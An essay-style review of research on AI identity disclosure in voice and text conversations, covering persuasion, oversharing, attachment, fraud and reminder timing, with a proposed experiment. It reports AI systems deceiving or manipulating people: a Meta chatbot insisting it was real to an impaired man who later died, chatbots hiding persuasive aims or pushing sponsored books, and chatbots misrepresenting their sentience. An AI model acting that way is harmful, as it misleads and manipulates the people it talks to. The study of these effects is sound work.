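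The most likely explanation for the difference is that people outside a trial choose when to use voice. Those who want to talk about their feelings may choose it, which would make voice look more emotional than it is. The trial removed that choice, though not completely, because people in the voice groups could still type to ChatGPT. A more lifelike voice didn't increase emotional talk in Phang and colleagues' data either. ChatGPT's older voice mode, which chained separate systems together, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than its newer speech-to-speech mode, though many users had not yet got used to the new one.

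Voice therefore probably makes the AI seem more like a person, but it doesn't reliably make people confide more. This doesn't settle whether callers keep the AI's identity in mind, since a caller may hold back because she remembers she is talking to a machine or because someone might overhear.

### The talk takes up attention

Spoken conversation leaves little room to think about anything else. The psycholinguist Stephen Levinson has pointed out that preparing to say even a single word takes about 600 milliseconds, much longer than the usual gap between speakers. People therefore have to start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. A caller who is listening to a question about dates, working out her answer and hunting for a doctor's letter has little attention left to think about whether she is talking to a person or an AI. Someone typing to a chatbot, by contrast, can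 stop for a minute and look at the screen.

One weakness of this argument is that the pressure isn't constant. It drops whenever the agent looks up a record, and the caller can instantly remember that she is talking to an AI. The agent may also remind her by accident, for instance by mishearing a name or leaving a long silence before it answers. Her awareness that it is an AI therefore probably comes and goes during a call rather than simply declining. A disclosure may also seem to last longer with a clumsy agent than with a good one, and callers will get fewer accidental reminders as voice agents improve.

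### When later messages contradict the disclosure

What the AI says after the disclosure also matters. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 825,000 exchanges from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to January 2026. ChatGPT presented itself as human-like in 47.1 per cent of its messages, and the rate doubled over the period. Users treated it as human-like in 22.5 per cent of theirs. The researchers used another OpenAI model to label the text of the conversations and didn't report voice use separately. They recruited only people with at least 100 conversations, so the figures describe committed users.

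In the video calls that Barrington and colleagues recorded, each side took about two turns a minute. At that rate, an agent would take 50 turns in a twenty-five-minute phone call. If the same 47.1 per cent of those were human-like, the caller would hear about 24 human-like turns after a single disclosure (50 × 0.471 ≈ 23.6). The real number would probably be lower, since a spoken turn is shorter than a typed answer and an insurer can tell its agent to avoid such language. But an agent that never claims to be human can still say "I know how hard that must have been".

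In August 2025, Reuters reported an extreme case from text chat. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke, had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that played a flirtatious young woman. The chat had a notice at the top that its messages were generated by AI, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The chatbot then repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He set out in March 2025 with a suitcase, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died of his injuries a few days later.

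It isn't possible to tell why the notice failed. Wongbandue may never have taken it in, or he may have read it and then believed the messages that contradicted it. He had also had a stroke, so his case is a poor guide to how most people would respond. Still, the case is relevant to voice because the written notice, much like a spoken one, appeared once at the start and the conversation then moved on. Wongbandue could have scrolled back to it, which a caller can't do with a spoken notice.

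### The sleeper effect

A disclosure can also lose its force after the conversation has ended. In the 1940s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues studied how the US Army's wartime films affected soldiers. The soldiers' opinions had moved further towards one film's message nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. Hovland's team suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source, and later forgotten the source but remembered the content. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

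The usual explanation today is that the effects of a message and of the reason to doubt it fade at different speeds. Suppose that the agent's arguments for the more expensive policy would move the caller 10 points towards buying it, but knowing that an AI made them reduces this by 6, so she moves 4 points on the day of the call. A month later, the arguments retain 70 per cent of their effect but the doubt retains only 20 per cent, so she has moved 5.8 points (10 × 0.7 − 6 × 0.2). She is now more inclined to buy than on the day of the call, even though she remembers less of it.

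The sleeper effect is real, but in a long series of experiments in the 1980s, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues got it reliably only when people learned the reason for doubt after hearing the message. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín also found that the effect was stronger in that order. An opening disclosure is safer because it comes before the message. If a caller asks at minute 25 whether she is talking to an AI, the truthful answer comes after most of the persuasion, when the effect is more likely.

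The sleeper effect also requires the reason for doubt to reduce persuasion at first, and the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had no effect on persuasion that could wear off later. The sleeper effect is a more serious concern for disclosures that do lower trust, such as one that reveals the agent's instructions to sell. It takes days or weeks to appear, so it can't explain what the caller does at minute 25, but it might matter if she goes away to think about the policy.

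### What weeks of use do

Researchers have followed chatbot users for weeks at a time, mostly in text chats. Fang's and Kirk's teams ran trials of this kind. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika to people who played word games. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited people who already had an AI companion and gave them a new, generic chatbot.

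| Study | Medium | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days |
| Phang and colleagues, usage analysis | Voice | About 6,000 heavy users | Up to 3 months |
| Kirk and colleagues | Chatbot on a text model | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Text | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days |
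| Hwang and colleagues | Generic chatbot | 110 | One chat a week for 4 weeks |

Only the OpenAI and MIT studies set out to examine voice, and their conversations were short. In Fang and colleagues' trial, average daily use was 5.56 minutes with the neutral voice, 6.16 with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, about the length of the insurance call, but almost nobody else came close. The trial therefore covers many sessions fairly well but includes very few long ones.

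The study also didn't measure whether people had the AI's identity in mind, only loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. At equal amounts of use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. On a five-point scale, dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging one. This advantage disappeared among people who used the chatbot most. In that group, people with the neutral voice had more problematic use and spent less time with other people than those using text.

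Those results count against the idea that voice quickly gets people absorbed in a relationship with an AI. They are not strong evidence, though, because only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and those who disliked the chatbot or got too involved with it may have dropped out. The trial also had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so researchers can't separate the effect of four weeks with ChatGPT from the effect of the season. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent, but that may be because lonely people use it more.

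Usage data also show little change in most people. Phang and colleagues tracked heavy users of ChatGPT's newer voice mode and measured how the share of conversations with emotional signs changed for those with at least 14 days of use. The share stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a small minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the rise. If everyone's awareness that they were talking to an AI steadily faded, one might expect emotional talk to rise in more than a small minority, although people can also talk emotionally to a chatbot while keeping firmly in mind that it is a machine.

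Text studies are more worrying, at least for people who want company. Hwang and colleagues studied people who already had an AI companion. At first, participants saw a generic chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but by the third weekly chat their views of the two had begun to converge. Because they already had a companion, they may have been quick to turn a new chatbot into another one. Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger wish to connect with others attributed more human qualities to Replika. Three weeks of chatting had no significant overall effect on social health compared with word games, but the people who saw the chatbot as most human reported the largest effects on their relationships with family and friends.

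Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that a chatbot's appeal can fade with familiarity without people becoming less attached to it. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. This fits Heyselaar's view that the appeal of a social machine wears off. Over the same month, however, participants became sadder when their conversations ended, by about 2 points a week across all versions and by more with the warm ones.

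At the end, participants could spend some of their time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers hadn't assigned people randomly to the two groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. People don't usually say goodbye to software, but a farewell doesn't prove that someone has forgotten she is talking to an AI. She may be polite by habit, or enjoy the pretence.

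People also tend to share more with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated their daily conversations with language models as slightly deeper and more intimate over successive sessions, and became more willing to act on the AI's suggestions. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion apps said they told their companions more over time, and some shared more than they had intended. One said that a companion "feels more like a person", whereas ChatGPT was a "very intelligent box that I put information into". That user knew that both were AI, so an identity disclosure would have been the same for each, even though they behaved differently.

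The longest conversations in this research were close to the length of the insurance call. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* followed 22 adults who spent a total of about 75 hours over a month in text chats with a companion called Day, in roughly 192 sessions averaging 23 minutes. One participant said of the chatbot, "It has a mind of its own." This impression was strongest when Day pressed people to say more about how something had made them feel, because persistence looked like intention. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants Day's hidden instructions. Some felt more in control, while others were disenchanted.

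### The experiment that is missing

A fairly simple experiment could show how long people keep an opening disclosure in mind during a voice conversation. The main difficulty is that any question about AI reminds people that they may be talking to one, and even an ordinary questionnaire can do this. For example, Guingrich and Graziano asked people to rate the statement "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself", which tells them that Replika is a chatbot. Asking someone at minute 5 would affect their answer at minute 25, so researchers would have to stop different people at different times.

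Researchers could recruit people to phone a helpline and make a claim for a cancelled holiday, using documents detailed enough to fill a 25-minute call. They wouldn't mention AI beforehand. Near the end, the agent would offer a more expensive policy and ask for a diagnosis that the claim didn't need. The researchers would randomly assign each caller to one of four groups.

| Group | Disclosure | When the call stops | What the group shows |
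|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | At the start | Minute 3 | How many callers took the disclosure in |
| Late stop | At the start | Minute 25 | How many still know it, and whether it affects them |
| Reminded | At the start and at minute 23 | Minute 25 | How callers behave with the fact fresh in mind |
| Undisclosed | None | Minute 25 | How many work it out by ear, or wrongly remember a notice |

The researchers would measure salience before asking anything about AI. They would record whether callers gave the diagnosis and accepted the policy, then ask them to describe the call in their own words and count how many mentioned "the AI" and how many mentioned "the lady". Pronouns alone would be a poor measure, because many people call a satnav "she". Callers could also do a short word-recognition task, which times how quickly they identify words. People recognise a word faster when a related idea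 is already active in their minds, so callers who were thinking of the speaker as an AI should identify "robot" faster than an equally common unrelated word. The researchers would ask "Who were you speaking to?" only after all of this.

Comparing the early-stop and late-stop groups on that last question would show how much awareness callers lose over the conversation. Comparing the late-stop and reminded groups would show how much salience they lose. If the late-stop callers could say that they had spoken to an AI but treated the offer as the undisclosed callers did, while the reminded callers treated it differently, then the late-stop callers had remembered the fact without keeping it in mind. If the reminded and undisclosed callers treated the offer alike, it could not be used to test salience, because even a recent reminder made no difference to how callers responded. The comparison would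 then have to rely on the word-recognition task.

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose that awareness falls from 90 per cent at minute 3 to 80 per cent at minute 25. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196 people.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the chance of detecting a real fall. The next bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the last is the size of the fall. Two hundred people per group would therefore be enough for this comparison. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90 to 85 per cent, would take about 680 per group. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the share of callers who withhold the diagnosis would take about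 290 per group.

At OpenAI's price, the voice layer for four groups of 200 full-length calls would cost $1,000. Paying callers $20 an hour, as Guingrich and Graziano did, would add about $9,300 if the call and the questions took 35 minutes. The researchers would need some extra recruits because people hang up, and they would have to compare hang-ups between groups in case the disclosure itself drove some callers away. They would also have to tell the callers who got no disclosure afterwards that they had spoken to an AI, as Barrington and colleagues did.

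A second version could test what happens over many sessions. Callers would talk to the same agent every day for four weeks. Half would hear a disclosure at the start of each call, and half would hear one only on the first day. Each week the researchers would question a different quarter of the callers and then drop them from the study, since the questions themselves would act as a reminder.

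## Whether knowing it is an AI changes what people do

Even if the woman on the phone to her insurer still remembers the opening disclosure at minute 25, it protects her only if she acts differently because of it and ends up better off. Researchers have tested fairly often whether people act differently, mostly in text, but have hardly tested whether they end up better off. The results suggest that when people know they are dealing with an AI, some leave early or never really start talking, but the AI persuades those who stay about as much as it would have anyway. The main evidence against that reading is an older study of sales calls.

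### An AI label and persuasion

The most direct test is a text-chat experiment that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran in late July 2026, the week before Article 50 took effect. Participants rated one of 60 policies before and after chatting with a bot instructed to argue for that policy with facts and evidence. They had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

About a third of participants saw no label. Another third saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner above and below the messages repeated this throughout the chat. This is far more disclosure than any phone call gives, and 97.8 per cent of this group correctly recalled the label afterwards. The chatbot still persuaded them about as much as it persuaded people who saw no label.

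A small experiment can miss a real difference, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether they could rule out one large enough to matter, and they could. After adjusting for people's starting views, they found that the two groups differed by 0.06 points on the 100-point scale, and they ruled out a gap of more than about 2 points in either direction. The label also didn't change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulated they felt.

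The likely explanation is that people learned nothing new from the label, since nearly everyone without one also knew they had talked to a chatbot. The experiment is therefore a good guide to people who already know they are talking to an AI, but not to someone on the phone who expects a human clerk.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, come closer to the second case, though they tested written messages, not a conversation. They gave 1,601 Americans a message generated by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and the third nothing. In the third group, 39 per cent thought the author was human and 31 per cent thought it was an AI, so the AI label was probably news to many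 of the people who got it. Of the people given that label, 94.6 per cent believed it.

The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label did not significantly change that. People who thought they were reading an AI moved about 1 point less than people who thought they were reading a human expert, and the true gap could be anywhere from almost 3 points less to slightly more. Among older people, though, the AI-labelled message was somewhat less persuasive than the human-labelled one.

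Conversations seem to work the same way. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking to a chatbot weakens belief in conspiracy theories even when people think the chatbot is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, say that chatbots do this "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that being known as an AI makes a chatbot less persuasive, but that a good argument can overcome this.

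Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than the same arguments attributed to a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that how persuasive people say an argument is doesn't always match whether it changes their minds. The insurer's caller could think less of the voice because it is an AI and still buy the policy.

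### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

The remaining third of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the same card and banner with added information. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, and named the position it would argue for. These additions roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. The chatbot couldn't have softened its arguments for this group, because the researchers never gave it information about which participants had seen which disclosure.

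These people resisted more. About 15.5 per cent openly disagreed with the chatbot, twice the share in the group with only the AI label. They were no angrier, but they found the conversation more manipulative, thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties for it. They didn't leave sooner than people who saw no label, and they wrote slightly more messages on average (3.4 against 3.0).

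Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with an older idea from advertising research, that people defend themselves against persuasion when they recognise it. Knowing that the speaker is an AI doesn't tell them that it is trying to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, from October 2026, fits this, since people in that study also needed a reason to doubt the chatbot on the subject being discussed.

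Shoppers may be harder to protect than voters, though. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book to keep, using either a search page or a text chat with one of five leading AI models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". On the search page, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would give. When the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one.

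Another group was warned that the same pushy chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. Of this group, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, a fall of 5.7 points that was not statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error, the warning might have reduced the figure by as much as 12 points, or not at all. Even 12 points would be less than a third of the 41 points by which the chatbot raised the figure above chance, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure removed about half the effect.

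The difference has several possible explanations, which the two experiments can't separate. Salvi and colleagues' warning was vaguer, and people have spent twenty years learning to ignore the word "Sponsored." The label may also have given participants little reason to resist, because a sponsored thriller is probably about as good as an unsponsored one, whereas learning that a chatbot is hiding its aims gives people a reason to be annoyed. Even with the labels in view, many participants didn't notice any steering.

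Revealing the sponsorship afterwards had little effect. Everyone could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book. When the researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used the pushy chatbot, including the group that had been warned.

An intent disclosure is also harder to deliver by voice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full card is nearly 200 words long, more than twice the 75 words that researchers think people can take in from a police warning. Reading it aloud at the speed of the video agents that Barrington and colleagues recorded would take well over a minute. An agent could say something much shorter, like "I've been asked to offer you a more expensive policy", at minute 24, when it would be most useful, but nobody has tested a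 version like that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosing the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which part caused the effect, and they accept that it may wear off as people get used to the disclosure.

EU law already requires something similar for political advertising. Under a 2024 regulation, advertisers must mark political adverts as such, name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest this as a better model than content labels. They also note that a statement of purpose depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. An insurer could truthfully have its agent say "I'm here to help you find the right cover", and the caller would learn nothing. They therefore want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

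### What happens on the phone

In all of these experiments, participants were reading and had to finish the conversation to be paid, whereas people who get a phone call can hang up.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied YunYou Freight, a Chinese company that matches truck drivers with loads. Its voice bot phones drivers, asks whether they still run a certain route and offers them a load. The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. In one, the bot introduced itself at the start as the company's AI customer service. In others, it did not disclose this but used interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", fillers such as "that, uh", or both. Another version combined the disclosure with both kinds of human-sounding speech.

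The table gives approximate results for four of the versions, calculated from the regression estimates in Xu and colleagues' appendix. "Interested" means the driver seemed willing to take the load.

| Version of the call | Responded | Interested | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, no disclosure | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| Plain speech, disclosure | 74% | 36% | 47% |
| Human-sounding speech, no disclosure | 92% | 49% | 58% |
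| Human-sounding speech, disclosure | 87% | 50% | 57% |

When the bot used plain speech, about 110 fewer of every 1,000 drivers would respond if it disclosed that it was an AI, but about 360 would be willing to take the load either way. The drivers who dropped out were apparently mostly ones who would have said no. Among those who did respond, the share willing to take the load was about 49 per cent with disclosure and 42 per cent without, which fits that explanation.

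The way the bot spoke mattered more than the disclosure. Adding hesitations and murmurs raised interest by about 13 points, and the disclosure did not reduce that gain. UNC Kenan-Flagler's summary of the study, *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, slightly overstates this by describing the benefit as similar with and without disclosure. That is right for interest, but the human-sounding bot still lost about 5 points of response when it disclosed. YunYou later adopted the human-sounding speech. Speaking style also affected sales in other voice-bot calls. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that statements sold better than questions, and that gentle and stern tones sold better than a flirtatious one.

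A company that has to disclose can recover most of the loss by making its bot's voice more human, and the disclosure laws don't prevent this. Some of the drivers may not have understood the disclosure. The Chinese phrase that the researchers translate as "AI customer service" literally means "intelligent customer service", and in the sample recording the bot's next line is "I am the dispatcher". The sample calls last between 32 and 56 seconds, and the calls date from 2022 or earlier, so these bots were much simpler than the insurer's.

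An earlier experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), found a much larger effect. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company to get a scripted sales call from a voice bot or a human worker. Customers who didn't know they were talking to a bot bought as often as those called by proficient workers, and four times as often as those called by inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed that it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7 per cent.

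The researchers also varied when customers learned about the bot. Some learned at the beginning, some after the conversation and some only after buying something, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the society that published the study. Later disclosure reduced the loss, and so did experience with AI. The researchers present late disclosure as a way for companies to limit the damage, but it defeats the purpose for customers, who find out after they have made up their minds. Article 50 rules it out by requiring notice by the first interaction, but a law that requires disclosure only on request, like Utah's for ordinary consumer sales, does not prevent it.

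### Leaving, or being less convinced

The experiments fit together fairly well if disclosure mainly affects whether people engage and has much less effect on how far the AI influences them once they do. Xu and colleagues' drivers left more often, but those who stayed were no harder to interest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to stay, and the label had no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say they couldn't measure whether a label discourages people from engaging at all. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of their disclosure cards, 15 gave up there or just afterwards, but these were paid study volunteers.

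Luo and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because disclosure still reduced sales after they accounted for hang-ups and unanswered calls. If disclosure worked only by making people hang up, the customers who stayed on the line should have bought about as often as before. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, had much shorter calls, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Someone who stays on the line for ten seconds to say "no thanks" arguably hasn't engaged either. Counting such calls as a failure to engage would save the explanation but make it hard to disprove. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare customers who heard the whole sales pitch with and without disclosure.

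The medium could also explain the gap between Luo's calls and the text experiments, since people may resist a disclosed voice more than a disclosed text. But Xu and colleagues also studied voice calls, and their drivers' interest didn't fall. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) even found an advantage for voice in an online experiment where 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model. Those who heard its answers as well as reading them rated the information as more accurate than those who only read them. Voice probably matters mainly because it is so easy to hang up on a stranger.

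The studies also differ in what people already knew. Luo's customers must have had little idea that they were talking to a bot, or the undisclosed one would not have matched skilled workers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants nearly all knew. This must explain some of the gap, but Gallegos and colleagues' readers often didn't know who had written their message, and the label still made no difference to them. What people think of AI has also changed since 2019, when a bot on the phone usually meant a robocall. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults in which 57.5 per cent of people who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. Nearly as many had decided against a purchase because of one. These people presumably knew that they were using a chatbot, and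 knowing didn't put them off.

The stakes are the hardest explanation to rule out. People who change their minds about a policy in a survey risk nothing. The truck drivers committed to very little, because the bot told them that someone would discuss the price later. Salvi and colleagues' readers were choosing between a book and a dollar. Only Luo's customers were deciding whether to spend their own money, and they were dealing with a financial company. Perhaps people check who is speaking only when a mistake would be expensive. If so, the text experiments understate how much a disclosure affects someone buying insurance.

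Newer field trials don't help much here. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of an AI sales agent, both AI groups disclosed that they were AI in the greeting and on request, in line with the Californian and European rules. That was right, but it means the trial can't show what the disclosure changed. Repeating Luo's experiment on European customers today would break the law in half of the calls.

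The current evidence supports this reading for short conversations with little at stake, but leaves it uncertain for expensive decisions. Disclosure seems to help people mainly by letting them leave, which the woman on the insurance line can't easily do because she called the insurer and needs her claim paid. In both phone experiments, the company made the call. If the insurer had called her to sell a policy, the same disclosure would probably have helped her more.

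Leaving doesn't always prevent harm, either. The drivers who dropped out seem to have lost little, because most of them didn't want the load. In Luo's experiment, about 80 of every 100 sales were lost, and nobody can say whether those purchases would have been good or bad for the customers. The researchers thought customers were judging the bot unfairly, since it was competent when nobody knew what it was. Intent disclosure has the same problem, because it halves the effect of honest and dishonest arguments alike. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that governments with something useful to tell people will be penalized for being open about it. To count as protection, a disclosure would have to put people off bad decisions more than good ones, and none of these experiments tested that.

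### Sharing and attachment

People could say more to a partner they know is an AI, because it won't judge them, or less, because it won't care. The experiment that tests this most directly is very small. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults chat by text with two partners about work, health, social life and personal goals. One partner was introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant, but both were the same chatbot with the same script.

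People wrote longer answers to Sam than to D12, felt that they had told Sam more and found Sam more comforting, though most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. A human name and a job title were enough to make them open up, whatever they believed. However, they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it.

This is weak evidence, because the study had 22 people in short conversations on fairly neutral topics, and some of them may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. If the finding is right, though, an insurer's greeting can cancel out its own disclosure. "Hi, I'm Hannah, an AI assistant" tells callers they are talking to an AI but also gives the AI a human name, and the name may influence what they go on to say more than the disclosure does.

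Xu and colleagues' experiment is about 500 times larger and took place by voice. Disclosure reduced the share of drivers who gave the bot information from about 50 to 47 per cent, which was not quite statistically significant. That share includes drivers who did not respond. Among those who did, sharing was no lower after the disclosure and may have been higher. Human-sounding speech raised the share by about 8 points, and by almost as much when the bot also disclosed, the same pattern as for interest in the loads. But in the sample recordings, drivers shared only what they would tell any dispatcher, such as where the truck is and whether it is empty. This is weak evidence about whether someone would reveal her father's diagnosis.

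Both experiments suggest that AI disclosure makes people share slightly less, if it has any effect, which somewhat eases the worry that it encourages oversharing. But the effect is too small to rely on. When the agent asks for the diagnosis at minute 25, telling the caller that the claim doesn't require it would protect them better.

There seems to be no experiment in which some people were told they were talking to an AI, others weren't, and both groups' attachment was measured. In the companion trials, people became attached even though they all knew they were using a chatbot, but it is unknown whether they would have become more attached without knowing. This gap may matter less than it seems, because hardly anyone uses a companion app for weeks without knowing it is an AI.

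### Fraud

A scammer who clones a grandson's voice to demand ransom is already committing a serious crime, so a duty to disclose gives him almost no further reason to stop. He will leave the notice out, and if he uses a commercial model, a one-sentence instruction may be enough to make it claim to be human.

Disclosure rules could help scammers if people come to rely on the notices. Suppose that out of 1,000 unexpected calls, 400 come from honest people, 580 from honest companies' AI agents and 20 from scammers' AI agents. With no disclosure, a caller has a 60 per cent chance of being an AI. If the honest companies disclose and the scammers don't, 420 calls arrive without a notice, and only 20 of those, or about 5 per cent, come from an AI. People who have learned to expect the notice would reasonably assume that a caller who doesn't give one is human.

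The same figures also support the rule. Scams make up 2 per cent of all calls but about 5 per cent of calls without a notice, so a call without one deserves more suspicion, even though it is less likely to be from an AI. Real figures would be less clear-cut, since many scammers are human and not every company complies. Still, it would be a mistake to teach the public that a call without a notice comes from a person.

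Supporters of disclosure rules can reply that the duty makes silence unlawful in itself, so the authorities don't have to prove intent, as they must for fraud or under California's bot law. Under Article 50, a recording of a call with no notice would be most of the evidence they need, unless the provider could show that the AI was obvious. In principle, they could act before anyone had lost money. If a scammer rents a commercial voice agent, the duty falls on its provider, a company the authorities may be able to find. The provider must have designed the agent to disclose that it is an AI, and the scammer has to get around that design. If he builds his own agent from a freely available model, he is the provider and can simply ignore the duty.

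The reply is strongest for companies that are legitimate but not scrupulous. If calls without a disclosure sell five times as much as calls with one, as they did in Luo and colleagues' study, such a company has a strong reason to leave the disclosure out. It also has an address, a bank account and a reputation, so a fine can deter it. Fines work only if somebody checks for violations, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's point about audits applies here too.

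Some frauds would work even if every AI disclosed that it was one. A scammer can use an AI voice that says "I'm your bank's AI assistant", which is false only about the bank, and then asks for a passcode. As more banks answer the phone with AI, that opening will sound more normal, and the accurate disclosure might even make the listener trust it. Knowing that a voice is an AI protects people from impersonation of a particular human being, but not from lies about which company the speaker works for.

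The table sets out the evidence for each harm.

| Harm | Evidence | Medium and length | What changed when people knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 1,500 people | Text chat, 2 to 6 turns | Nothing measurable with an AI label; about half the persuasion when people also learned the chatbot's purpose and instructions |
| Persuasion | Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 people | One written message | No significant change |
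| Persuasion | Salvi and colleagues, 2,012 people | Text chat while choosing a book | No significant change from a warning and "Sponsored" labels |
| Persuasion | Xu and colleagues, 11,000 drivers | Phone calls, under a minute in the samples | 11 points fewer responded; interest in the load unchanged |
| Persuasion | Luo and colleagues, 6,200 customers | Scripted phone sales calls | Purchases fell by about 80 per cent |
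| Sharing too much | Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 22 people | Short text chats | Shorter answers to the partner introduced as a chatbot |
| Sharing too much | Xu and colleagues, 11,000 drivers | Phone calls, under a minute in the samples | No significant change |
| Dependence | Companion trials in which everyone knew | Mostly text, three to four weeks | Not tested, because no group went without the knowledge |
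| Deception or fraud | Argument only | None | Not tested |

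## Whether repeated reminders work better

The opening disclosure in the insurance call comes about twenty-four minutes before it might matter, so the obvious remedy is to repeat it. Some American laws already require reminders every hour or every three hours, and the European Commission expects them in riskier conversations. Nobody seems to have compared spoken reminders with a single spoken notice, and the nearest experiments in text are small or measure something slightly different. Whether reminders are a good idea probably depends on their timing and wording, and on whether the listener already knew she was talking to an AI.

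### Timing, wording and voice

A reminder at a fixed interval is easy to program and audit because it needs only a clock, but its timing doesn't depend on what is happening in the conversation. It may play while the caller is reading out her policy number, long before the agent starts selling.

A triggered reminder is given when a particular event occurs. Some of these events are steps the company's own agent is about to take, such as offering a policy, asking for a diagnosis, moving from claims to sales or opening a new session. The company doesn't have to detect these steps, so an insurer could write the reminder into the same part of the script as the policy offer.

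Distress and confusion are harder to use as triggers because the agent has to infer them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 callers are confused about who they are talking to, and that a detector correctly flags 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950. It would trigger about 88 reminders, of which 40 would reach confused callers. The other 48 would each take three seconds of a caller's time, which matters little on a claims line. False alarms matter more on a companion app, where a badly timed reminder might upset a lonely user.

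*CompanionSim* (2026), which uses synthetic conversations to evaluate AI companions, points out that isolation, unhealthy attachment and overdependence can develop over many turns without the user typing anything that would set off an ordinary safety filter.

The chatbot's own messages may be a better trigger for reminders. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed text chats by heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50 per cent longer. These are correlations in an unusual group of users, so they don't show that the messages kept people talking. A reminder still makes sense after a chatbot claims to be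 sentient, because the claim undercuts the disclosure, though it would be better if the chatbot never made the claim.

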